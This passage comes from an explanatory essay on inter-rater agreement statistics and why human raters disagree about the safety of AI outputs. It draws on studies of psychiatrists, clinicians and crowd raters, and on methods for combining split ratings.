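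Fleiss's kappa avoids this by calculating chance agreement from all the raters' labels pooled, and gives 0.17 in both cases. It also works for more than two raters. For each item, you find the share of rater pairs that agree, then average these shares across items and correct for chance as before. It doesn't solve the problem of rare harms, which *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* says affects all kappa-like measures.

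### When the ratings are scores

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad. That is reasonable for labels, but on a five-point scale a 4 and a 5 are much closer than a 1 and a 5. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, takes the size of each difference into account:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

On an interval scale, where the step from 1 to 2 counts the same as the step from 4 to 5, D_o is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item. D_e is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data, whichever items they belong to.

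Suppose Maya scores four replies 4, 4, 5, 5 and Tom scores them 2, 2, 3, 3. They differ by two points on every reply, so D_o is 4. D_e is the average squared difference across all 28 pairs of the eight scores. The squared differences add up to 80, so D_e is 80/28, or about 2.86. Alpha is 1 − 4/2.86, which is −0.40.

Maya and Tom rank the four replies identically, even though their alpha is negative. A negative alpha means only that two scores for the same reply differ more, on average, than two scores picked at random. That can happen when one rater is always harsher and the replies are of similar quality. Here, subtracting each rater's average from their scores raises alpha to 1. Opposed rankings can also produce a negative alpha. If Tom had scored the replies 5, 5, 4, 4, it would be −0.75. You need to look at the scores to tell which has happened. In a small sample, alpha can also be negative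 by chance, as *The emotions that we perceive in music* (2019) points out.

The same difference in severity can produce a good alpha if the items vary more. If Maya scores four replies 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale and Tom scores them 1, 3, 5 and 7, they are still two points apart on every reply, but alpha is 0.71.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is another measure for numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the items:

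ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

Rater variance comes from some raters being harsher on average than others. The consistency version of the ICC leaves it out of the formula because that version measures only whether raters order and space the items in the same way. For Maya and Tom's first four replies, item variance is 1/3, rater variance is 2 and there is no residual variance, so their ICC is 0.14 for agreement and 1.00 for consistency. Because the two versions can differ this much, readers can't properly interpret an ICC unless the paper says which one it used.

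| Measure | Number of raters | Suitable ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Usually two | Labels |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Labels |
| Fleiss's kappa | Two or more | Labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, and some ratings may be missing | Labels, ranks or numerical scores |
| ICC | Two or more | Numerical scores |

Alpha can be calculated even when some ratings are missing, which is useful in large evaluations, where no rater sees every output. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a worked example with four raters and twelve items, in which seven of the 48 ratings are missing. Krippendorff drops an item only when it has a single rating, since there is nothing to compare it with.

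But you have to choose which kind of scale alpha's formula assumes, and the choice can change the score a lot. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people rate 40 newspaper articles by how strong they made a political challenger look, from 0 for a sure loser to 3 for a likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when the ratings were treated as ranks, but 0.48 when they were treated as unordered labels. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, so the lower score makes the raters look much further apart than they were.

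### How high is high enough?

Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha are the best known. Researchers who follow them rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, which means that raters disagree at most a fifth as much as chance would predict. They draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80, where raters disagree up to a third as much as chance would predict. The thresholds go back to a 1969 study of violence on television, in which Krippendorff and his co-authors adopted them as a policy. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) calls them a common rule of thumb, which seems right, because the mathematics of alpha doesn't determine how much disagreement is acceptable.

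Psychologists often judge the ICC by bands that Domenic Cicchetti published in 1994. Below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent. These bands are also conventions, and much more lenient ones. A coefficient of 0.62 would be "good" by Cicchetti's bands but too low for even a tentative conclusion by Krippendorff's rule. It would be "substantial" by the bands in *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which introduces a software package for calculating alpha, although the paper adds that a suitable threshold may depend on the context. Hayes and Krippendorff note that with two raters and numerical scores, alpha is the same as an early form of the ICC, apart from a correction for small samples, so the choice of measure doesn't explain these different verdicts.

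The ICC also gives different results for one rater's scores and for a panel's average. If the ICC for a single rater is 0.50, the ICC for the average of three such raters is 0.75, so the reliability of the same ratings can be called "fair" or "excellent".

The coefficient is also an estimate. For the newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff drew 10,000 random samples from their pairs of ratings and calculated alpha for each sample. The middle 95 per cent of the results ran from 0.71 to 0.81. They put the probability that the true alpha was below 0.80 at about 95 per cent, and the probability that it was below 0.70 at about 1 per cent. Researchers may need many ratings to be confident that alpha clears a threshold. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a program that researchers use to label texts, recommends at least 139 codings for two people who use four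 equally common labels and want to establish an alpha of 0.80 at the 5 per cent significance level.

*The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for education researchers, notes that lower thresholds, such as a kappa of 0.4, are more likely to be used when the underlying truth is uncertain. It adds that they may be more acceptable in large data sets, where errors in individual labels can average out. This is reasonable if the disagreements are random slips, but disagreements that come from different standards won't average out. If some raters require a disclaimer and others don't, a million labels will give a very precise estimate of the mix of the two groups' verdicts, but won't show which requirement the evaluation should use. We therefore need to know why the raters disagree before deciding whether 0.4 is good enough.

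### Agreement without correctness, and correctness without agreement

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Stability means that the same person gives the same ratings again. Replicability means that different people, working independently from the same instructions, give the same ratings. Accuracy means that the ratings match a trusted standard. Agreement between raters is evidence of replicability, which Krippendorff ranks above stability and below accuracy. He recommends replicability because a trusted standard is rarely available, and researchers who had one would have little need for raters.

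Raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong. If they are told to fail any output that contains the word "kill", they will agree about nearly everything, but they will fail a correct explanation of how to kill a frozen computer process. Raters may also agree about something other than what the evaluator wanted to know. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians who compared pairs of medical answers from language models and also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. Features such as length and clarity explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than the safety ratings did, so unanimous preferences in such a test wouldn't show that the winning answer was safer. Similarly, the alpha of 0.91 among the five AI judges in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) shows that they gave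 similar scores but doesn't establish that they judged well.

Some procedures also inflate agreement. Krippendorff warns against choosing raters who know each other well, giving them undocumented training, and letting them settle doubtful cases by consensus. Agreement reached this way doesn't show that another group could reproduce the ratings from the instructions alone.

Low agreement doesn't show that a question has no correct answer. The two vets had a kappa of 0.18 for dogs' left eyes and 0.91 for their right eyes, though the anatomy of both eyes is a matter of fact. The raters who were 90 per cent accurate had a kappa of 0.25 when one output in twenty was unsafe, although every output had a correct label. Low agreement can come from rare harms, hard cases, tired raters, vague instructions or a narrow range of items. Elhassan and colleagues add that clinicians may disagree because a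 question leaves out details or because they make different assumptions about risk. A single coefficient can't show which of these causes is responsible.

### Telling noise from different standards

Having raters score some items twice, as described earlier, also works for pass-or-fail verdicts. If Maya and Tom each change about 15 verdicts out of 100 the second time, carelessness could explain all 15 of their disagreements. If each changes only two, it could explain very few. But a rater who remembers her first verdicts, or misreads the instructions the same way both times, will look too consistent, and one who changed her standard between sessions will look careless.

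Differences in severity are easy to find when raters give scores. You compare the raters' averages on the same items, subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores, and calculate alpha again. If alpha rises sharply, as it did for Maya and Tom, the raters mostly agree about which replies are better but differ about how high a score to give. This is a fairly simple difference in standards, since they could agree on where to set the pass mark. The raters must have scored the same items, because otherwise a rater with a low average may just have been given worse replies.

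For pass-or-fail verdicts, you can count the disagreements in each direction to see whether one rater may just be more lenient. If Tom used a more lenient version of Maya's standard and made no mistakes, he would pass everything that she passed. In their first set of 100 outputs, he passed ten that she failed, but he also failed five that she passed. Leniency can't explain those five, so either someone made a mistake or Tom objects to something that Maya doesn't mind. The vets' disagreements about left eyes were more lopsided, with six in one direction and one in the other, so one vet may have been stricter.

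With a larger panel, you can look for groups of raters who agree with each other and disagree with everyone else. Suppose six raters judge the same outputs. In one panel, every pair agrees 72 per cent of the time. In another, the raters form two groups of three, with 90 per cent agreement inside each group and 60 per cent between them. Average agreement is 72 per cent in both panels, but the first looks like scattered errors, while the second looks like two different standards. To see the difference, you need the agreement score for every pair. Two raters can't reveal groups, and a small panel may appear to split into groups by chance. Even a real split doesn't always come from different values, because three people who trained together could share a misunderstanding.

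#### Clear and borderline cases

Evaluators can also compare agreement on clear items with agreement on borderline ones. A careless rater will make mistakes on both. Raters with different standards should agree on the clear items and disagree where their standards lead to different answers. Raters who share a standard may also disagree on borderline items if the facts are hard to judge, so this check is better at detecting carelessness than at proving that standards differ.

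Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report such a comparison in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*. They tested AI agents that operate a smartphone for its user, to see what each did at risky moments, such as a payment request. Two people who work in product operations at internet companies labelled a sample of the agents' actions as safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful. The raters worked independently and didn't know which agent had taken each action.

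| Outputs | Number | Agreement | Kappa | 95% confidence interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 158 | 86.1% | 0.781 | 0.685 to 0.866 |
| Borderline | 40 | 85.0% | 0.748 | 0.570 to 0.910 |

The researchers calculated these figures before a third expert settled the disputed cases. This is the right order, because adjudication replaces the disagreement being measured with a single answer. Percentage agreement was about the same as in both of Maya and Tom's sets, but kappa was higher because the two experts had three labels and used them more evenly, so they would have agreed by chance only about 40 per cent of the time.

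Surprisingly, the two experts agreed nearly as well on the borderline outputs as on the others. Most of their disagreements may have been slips, which would be about equally common on both kinds of output. But they disagreed about only six of the 40 borderline outputs, and the confidence intervals overlap so widely that agreement could be substantially higher on either kind. The result also depends on what made an output "borderline", since a case that is hard for an automatic scorer may be easy for a person. Both experts were also following the same written protocol about what an agent may do without asking the user again, which should have removed many of the differences in standards that would otherwise show up in borderline cases.

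Another experiment by Tang and colleagues gives an idea of how large those differences could be. Under their strict protocol, an agent should ask the user whenever it may need further permission. Under their minimal protocol, it may go ahead if the user's instruction already gives permission. Tang and colleagues scored the same 200 stored outputs from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro under both protocols. The share labelled safe fell from 62.5 per cent under the strict protocol to 36 per cent under the minimal one, and the share labelled unsafe rose from 7.5 to 34 per cent. At least 53 outputs therefore changed labels.

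If two raters each applied a different one of these protocols without error, they would agree on at most 73.5 per cent of the outputs, and their kappa would be no higher than 0.60, well below the two experts' 0.78. Each would give the same verdicts if asked to rate the outputs again, and all their disagreements would come from the rule about permission.

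## Why do human raters disagree about the safety of AI answers?

The two experts who labelled smartphone agents' actions followed one detailed protocol and agreed fairly well. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies also shared a rubric but agreed much less.

For that study, Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, addiction and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, for 360 replies in total. After a 90-minute practice session, the psychiatrists independently scored every reply on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. Each then gave a 45- to 60-minute interview.

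| Factor | ICC for one rater | Krippendorff's alpha | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
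| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is below 0.40, which is poor reliability even on Cicchetti's lenient scale, and every alpha is far below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for a tentative conclusion.

The interviews revealed three outlooks. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that avoided harm even if they did little else. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe reply could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. Rater C stressed culture, because a reply that works for one community might be completely wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, and that neither averaging the ratings nor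 using a larger panel can resolve it.

### Is the psychiatrists' disagreement irreducible?

The case for principled disagreement is strongest on the boundaries scale, where Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because they didn't explicitly say that the user was talking to an AI. But a clearer rubric would also have helped most here. Rater C told the interviewers they were surprised by how few replies included this statement, which suggests that the practice session hadn't revealed the requirement. The session had to cover eight scales in 90 minutes.

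Their scores would have converged if one added sentence had said either that a reply needs an explicit statement to score above 2 or that a referral to a professional is enough. They might still have disagreed about which standard was right.

Two of the statistics are weaker evidence than they look. For example, of the 170 replies that Rater A scored 4 on boundaries, Rater C scored 163 a 2. But Rater C gave nearly every reply a 2, so we would expect about 157 such cases even if the two raters' scores were unrelated.

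Jafari and colleagues take the other statistic, the alpha of −0.203, to mean that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. A difference in severity can also make alpha negative, as it did for Maya and Tom, and the psychiatrists differed a lot in severity. The variance between their three averages on boundaries is about 0.82, roughly twice the variance of a typical rater's own scores. The ICC for boundaries is also slightly positive, at 0.09, which it couldn't be if the raters had tended to rank the replies in opposite orders. On a rough calculation, removing the differences in severity would raise it to about 0.3. That is still poor, so severity explains only part of the disagreement, but the raters did tend weakly to favour the same replies.

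The harm scores are a bigger problem for the idea that each psychiatrist had one coherent outlook. In the rubric used by Jafari and colleagues, higher scores for severity and likelihood mean less harm. On severity, a 1 is a reply likely to lead to death or irreversible harm, and a 5 is a reply with no foreseeable harm. On likelihood, a 1 means that a user is almost certain to act on the harmful content, and a 5 means that there is no harmful content or that the reply discourages harm. The raters had these descriptions in front of them as they worked, so Rater C, who averaged 4.73 and 4.78, was the least worried of the three. Yet the paper says that higher scores on these scales mean more harm, and it describes Rater C as finding the replies both more dangerous and less therapeutic than the others did.

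Rater C may still have been consistent, since you can think that a reply is unlikely to hurt anyone and still think that the AI should admit to being an AI. But Jafari and colleagues describe a different outlook. They also call Rater A safety-first, although Rater B was the most worried about harm. If you interview three people after they have given different scores, you can probably find an outlook to explain each person's scores. It would be more convincing to ask new raters about their outlook first and then predict their scores.

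Jafari and colleagues also say that experts disagreed most where the stakes were highest. In their abstract, they rank suicide and self-harm above every other category. But in their detailed results, which measure how far the three scores typically lay from their mean, replies that might reinforce hallucinations come first at 0.602 of a point, followed by suicidal thoughts at 0.598 and self-harm at 0.566. ADHD comes last at 0.461. They report a p-value of about 0.02 for the gap of about a seventh of a point between suicidal thoughts and ADHD, but ten categories can be paired in 45 ways, and a gap of that size between two categories near the extremes could easily arise by chance. The list of the ten most disputed replies supports their claim somewhat better, since seven of them concern suicide or self-harm.

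A rule about disclaimers would not improve agreement on the other seven factors, which also had poor reliability. This may be partly because the replies were too similar. Most of the averages on the two harm scales are around 4 or higher, and an ICC is low when the items hardly differ. The raters also don't seem to have judged each factor separately. Scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, and Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries, which should have had little to do with each other, correlated at 0.90. Rater B may have formed one general impression of each reply and based several scores on it.

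The study shows that certified psychiatrists can disagree badly even after training, and that at least one large disagreement came from a standard applied deliberately. It doesn't show that most of the disagreement would remain under a better rubric.

### Careless raters

Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so we can't tell how often they would have contradicted themselves. Larger studies have looked for carelessness in other ways.

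An early example is a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke a Google chatbot into saying something unsafe. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to rate 350 of these conversations. Each person rated all 350, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. Another 173 raters in the United States and India rated a separate set of 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings.

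Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters (15 per cent) from the first group and 13 of the 173 (8 per cent) from the second for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These removals were enough to change some results.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. After 19 of the 123 raters were removed, 61 of the remaining 104 (59 per cent) called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. If the 19 had been kept and had all clicked "safe" without reading, the "unsafe" share would have been just under half. Doubling the panel wouldn't have helped if the same proportion of the new raters had clicked without reading.

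But evaluators can easily mistake an unusual standard for carelessness. Homan and colleagues first flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same response too often, or took an unusually short or long time, and then inspected their answers by hand. Rater C gave 92 per cent of the replies the same score on boundaries and would probably have been flagged. The reason for those scores emerged only in the interview. Removing raters simply for disagreeing also raises agreement, whether or not they were careless.

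Test questions with obvious answers are a safer way to detect unreliable raters. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how harmful AI-generated images were, and included five harmless items, such as an ordinary photo of an Irish dog. They used these items to flag raters, and read flagged raters' comments before excluding anyone. They also flagged raters who chose "not harmful" very often, which is riskier because some people may really find most of the images harmless.

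In both projects, the remaining raters still disagreed a great deal, so carelessness can't be the main explanation. However, checks like these miss occasional slips by conscientious raters.

### Missing context

The lynching conversation is also hard to judge because it is so short. The user might be making a threat, playing a game or planning to visit a historical site. Raters have to guess which, so two raters with the same standard can guess differently.

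The psychiatrists also had too little information about the user. Rater A pointed out that a user's age, stage of development and support from others all matter, and that raters could see none of them. A clinician would normally also know the patient's history, see their posture and hear their tone of voice. Evaluators could supply some of this context by telling raters to assume, for example, that the user is 16, lives with their parents and has no therapist. Raters would then have less reason to imagine different people, but their ratings might not apply to other users.

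Adding a paragraph of context about an imaginary patient wouldn't make experts certain or remove all their disagreement, because they can disagree and predict poorly even with a real patient in the room. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the DSM-5, the American manual for diagnosing mental disorders, in which clinicians assessed real patients and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder. They also cite a review of studies in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance.

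It is also hard to say how often raters disagree because context is missing. Elhassan and colleagues say that real clinical questions are often underspecified, but a simple proxy for missing context flagged at most 5.6 per cent of their own questions in any specialty they list. The proxy may well have missed cases, because a question can pass an automated check and still leave out what a doctor most needs to know.

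### Different experience

Thirty-six per cent of the 25 White raters called the lynching conversation unsafe, compared with 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters were more sensitive to the reference because of generations of racial violence against Black Americans. The researchers chose this conversation to illustrate a contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows that the make-up of a panel can determine its verdict. If panels decided by majority vote, one drawn at random from a large group with the White raters' percentage would probably not call the conversation unsafe, while one drawn from a group with the Black raters' percentage probably would.

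| Panel drawn from | Chance of an "unsafe" verdict with 5 raters | Chance of an "unsafe" verdict with 25 raters |
|---|---|---|
| A group in which 36% say "unsafe" | 25% | 7% |
| A group in which 70% say "unsafe" | 84% | 98% |

Larger panels make each group's verdict more predictable, but they also make the two groups' verdicts more likely to differ.

Homan and colleagues also looked for patterns across all the conversations, using 101,286 ratings from 252 raters. Neither ethnicity nor gender made a clear difference by itself once they held the other characteristics constant, but some combinations did. They estimate that East Asian women were 53.5 per cent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to give an answer other than "safe". The Asian category used for the first estimate had only 24 raters, including men,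 so a few unusual people could have had a large effect.

Their results for age are confusing. They write that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but the caption to one of their graphs describes "unsafe" ratings as falling with age. It is also unclear how much demographics explain overall. In the models that use all the ratings, the predictors together account for 28 to 30 per cent of the variation, but they include the phase of data collection, which was linked to the largest differences. Age, gender, ethnicity and education must therefore account for less, and the published figures don't show how much less. Country isn't among the predictors, even though many of the raters were in India.

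Rastogi and colleagues designed their study to make such comparisons easier. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people from 30 groups, formed by combining two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. After quality checks, they kept 637 raters, who lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Each rater saw about 50 of 1,000 images, along with the prompts that had produced them, and scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. People from 20 to 30 of the groups rated each image.

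Inter-rater reliability was only 0.24, but the researchers had chosen images that divided people. They drew them from a larger collection in which each image already had six safety labels, giving priority to images with three "unsafe" and three "safe" labels. About half the images in the original collection had five or six "unsafe" labels, compared with only 107 of the final thousand. The 0.24 is therefore weak evidence of how much people disagree over ordinary AI images.

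The differences between demographic groups were real but small. The table shows the probability that a rater from the first group gives a higher score than a rater from the second, where 50 per cent means no difference.

| Comparison | "How harmful do you find this?" | "How harmful would others find this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Black and White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Raters aged 18–27 and raters aged 44 or over | 50.3% | 50.2% |

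The first question is about the rater's own reaction. If a woman answers "very" and a man answers "not at all", they may not disagree, because each may be reporting their own reaction correctly. Contextualism, which seemed doubtful as an account of "this is harmful", fits this question well. When the question was about other people, the gender and ethnicity gaps shrank by more than half. So some of the apparent disagreement between groups depends on what the evaluator asks.

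Most of the disagreement was also within demographic groups. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement among each group's members by their agreement with everyone else. For most groups the ratio was close to 1, so members agreed with each other about as much as with outsiders. The highest ratios were about 1.4, for Black raters aged 18 to 27, and about 1.3, for Black raters aged 28 to 43. If the younger group agreed with outsiders at the overall level of 0.24, its members would have agreed with each other at about 0.34. You therefore can't predict a rater's verdict with much confidence from their age, gender and ethnicity.

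Small average differences can still matter for particular images. In simulations using 450 images chosen for possible bias, five-person panels of South Asian, of Latinx and of Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images (about 5 or 6 per cent) that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. An evaluation whose raters all come from one background may miss such cases however many raters it has.

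Professional training can also divide raters. Google's trust and safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict in 34 per cent of the 350 chatbot conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30 per cent of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4 per cent. These experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied a stricter policy or noticed breaches that other people missed.

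Experts are sometimes more lenient than other raters. Rastogi and colleagues found that raters trained in safety policy passed many images, especially ones involving bias, that a more diverse panel considered harmful. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the trained raters, though, because the researchers had picked 366 of the 1,000 images from cases where the person who submitted the image called it unsafe and all five trained raters disagreed.

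Raters' experience can lead them to disagree in two ways, which call for different responses. A Black rater may recognise a racist reference that a White rater doesn't know. The first rater then has evidence that the second lacks, and the second may change their verdict on hearing it. But if both understand the reference and it distresses only one of them, explaining it won't resolve the disagreement, and the evaluator has to decide whose reaction the score should measure.

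### When the question leaves the standard open

In many evaluations, raters choose the better of two answers without a rubric, so each rater has to decide how much safety matters compared with clarity or detail. Elhassan and colleagues studied how clinicians make this choice. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 language models, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria that included harmlessness and accuracy, where −1 or −2 meant a clinically important failure.

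The clinicians' favourite model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0 per cent of its ratings, while the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2 per cent. Across the twelve models with published figures, popularity had almost no relation to the failure rate (the rank correlation works out at about 0.06, although one of the paper's graphs gives −0.64). But different models answered different questions, and some had to interpret medical images, so we can't tell from these figures which model is safer.

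The individual choices are more informative, and less alarming than the paper's title, *Preferred, Not Safer*, suggests. In the 5,168 comparisons with full scores, clinicians preferred the answer they had rated less harmless only 4.0 per cent of the time. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the preferred answer was no more harmless than the other in 46.0 per cent of cases, but that figure includes ties, where harmlessness gave no reason to choose either answer. When the two answers' scores differed, clinicians chose the more harmless one about 93 per cent of the time and the more accurate one about 97 per cent. These percentages may slightly overstate how much harmlessness and accuracy guided the clinicians' choices, since a person who likes an answer may score it generously on everything.

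Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the choices than safety did, but this finding also needs careful interpretation. On a scale where 0 means no explanatory power, these surface features scored 0.588, harmlessness and accuracy scored 0.551, and all the features together scored 0.731, so the two groups overlap heavily in what they explain. It is also odd to call completeness a surface feature, because an answer that leaves out a warning sign may be dangerous.

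Elhassan and colleagues compared how well clinicians agreed on each criterion, though disagreement wasn't the main focus of their study. The clinicians agreed most on fairness, confidence and awareness of context, moderately on safety, and less still on accuracy. This is surprising if you expect people to agree more about facts than about values, since accuracy is the most factual criterion on the list and fairness is one of the least factual.

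Clinicians may disagree about accuracy because judging it takes specialist knowledge. The questions covered 76 specialties, and doctors in different countries may follow different guidelines. The models also made many errors on hard technical tasks, such as reading heart traces, where clinicians rated 86.9 per cent of answers as failures on accuracy. Failures of fairness may have been rarer or more obvious. Whatever the reason, an evaluator can't conclude that a disagreement is about values just because it is large.

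### Different values

Two raters may know the same things and read the rubric the same way, but still disagree because they care about different outcomes. A strict rule about disclaimers may stop people from relying too heavily on a chatbot, but it may also drive away people who have nobody else to talk to. A rater who worries more about overreliance will want the disclaimer, and one who worries more about driving people away may not.

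Differences in values probably explain some disagreements about safety, but none of the four projects measured values directly. Jafari and colleagues inferred the psychiatrists' values from interviews. The other researchers recorded age, gender, ethnicity or profession, and two people who match on all of these can have very different values. Rastogi and colleagues suggest studying individual value profiles. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from errors and poorly designed tasks. Until someone does that work, there is no good estimate of how much disagreement about safety comes from values.

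### What more raters and better instructions can fix

| Cause of disagreement | More raters | Better instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional slips | Help, because slips in different directions cancel out | Help a little |
| Habitual carelessness | Don't help if the new raters are just as careless | Don't help much, but test questions can catch it |
| Missing context | Average over the users that raters happen to imagine | Help, if they describe the user and the situation |
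| Unclear rubric | Show how common each reading is | Remove most of it |
| Different experience | Help to spot harms if the new raters have different backgrounds | Help when one rater knows something that others can learn |
| Different values | Show how common each view is | Bring scores together by choosing one view for everybody |

In the last row, better instructions lead raters to give the same ratings but don't resolve their underlying disagreement. If a company tells its raters that every reply must include a disclaimer, even those who think the rule is bad can apply it. The company has then made the value judgement itself, and high agreement among the raters is not evidence that it chose well.

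Adding raters can also produce misleading reliability. On boundaries, the ICC for one psychiatrist was 0.087. By the standard formula for averages, the average rating of 32 similar psychiatrists would have an ICC of 0.75, which Cicchetti would call excellent, but that average would still depend on how many of them required an explicit disclaimer.

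## How should split ratings be combined?

Suppose five raters score a chatbot reply for safety, from 1 (clearly unsafe) to 5 (clearly safe). Three give it a 1 and two give it a 5. An evaluation that needs a gold label has to combine these five scores into one, and the usual rules for doing so give different results.

| Rule | Result for 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | What it assumes about ground truth | Whom it favours |
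|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.6 | There is a true score, and raters err upwards as often as downwards | Raters who use the ends of the scale |
| Median | 1 | There is a true score, and a few raters may miss it badly | The rater in the middle |
| Majority | Unsafe | There is a correct verdict, and each rater is more likely to be right than wrong | The largest group |
| Fail if anyone objects | Unsafe | Harms are real but easy to miss | The strictest rater |
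| Report the split | 60% unsafe, 40% safe | Nothing | Whoever chose the panel |

The mean of 2.6 doesn't match any rater's opinion of the reply. Jafari and colleagues call such labels "arithmetic compromises". Averaging also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. If the three critical raters had given the reply a 2 instead of a 1, the mean would be 3.2, and the reply would pass with a pass mark of 3 even though most of the panel still thought it should fail.

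Means can also hide failures. Elhassan and colleagues collected clinicians' ratings in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar averages for harmlessness, 0.87 and 0.92 on a scale from −2 to +2. But GPT-5 failed in 14.5 per cent of its ratings, about twice Gemini's 7.2 per cent. These figures can't show which model is safer.

A rater can't shift the median by exaggerating, because lowering a score that is already below the median doesn't change it. The median can be unstable, though. If one of the three critical raters changed a 1 to a 5, the median would jump from 1 to 5, while the mean would rise only from 2.6 to 3.4.

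Majority voting works well when a question has a correct answer. If five raters are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. If there is no correct answer, the majority shows only which standard is most common on the panel. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) examines comments in several Arabic dialects that three people had labelled as sexist or not. Of the comments it looked at closely, 19 made derogatory generalisations about women but had a majority label of "not sexist". One of the three people had called 14 of those comments sexist, but an AI model that agreed with that person would be marked wrong when scored against the majority label.

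Failing a reply whenever any rater objects catches more harms but also blocks more harmless replies. Suppose each rater independently fails 60 per cent of harmful replies and 5 per cent of harmless ones. A panel of five would then block 99 per cent of harmful replies and 23 per cent of harmless ones. A panel of twenty would block 64 per cent of harmless ones. The rule gets stricter as the panel grows, even if no rater's standard changes.

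When a judgement has a correct answer, we can choose a rule by weighing how bad each kind of mistake is. In the earlier example, that meant blocking any reply with more than a 5 per cent chance of being harmful. Suppose harmful and harmless replies are equally common, and the five raters are each right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. A reply that two raters fail and three pass has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, so we should block it. A reply that only one rater fails has a 1.5 per cent chance, so we should release it. The best rule for this panel is therefore to block a reply if at least two raters fail it, which is stricter than a majority vote and more lenient than a veto.

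### Estimating who is reliable

All these rules treat raters equally, but some raters may be better than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from medical records even when nobody knows the patients' true answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
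2. Treat these guesses as correct, and calculate how often each rater fails safe items and passes unsafe ones.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each item is safe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Step 3 uses the formula

P(safe, given the ratings) ∝ (share of items that are safe) × P(first rater's rating, if safe) × P(second rater's rating, if safe) × ...

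with a matching formula for "unsafe". We then scale the two results so that they add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the raters' errors are independent once we know the true label.

Dawid and Skene's method can work very well if there are true labels to find. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve raters, two of whom are wrong more often than chance. With three ratings per item, majority voting recovered 81.2 per cent of the true labels, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.2 per cent. Without the two bad raters, the method's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

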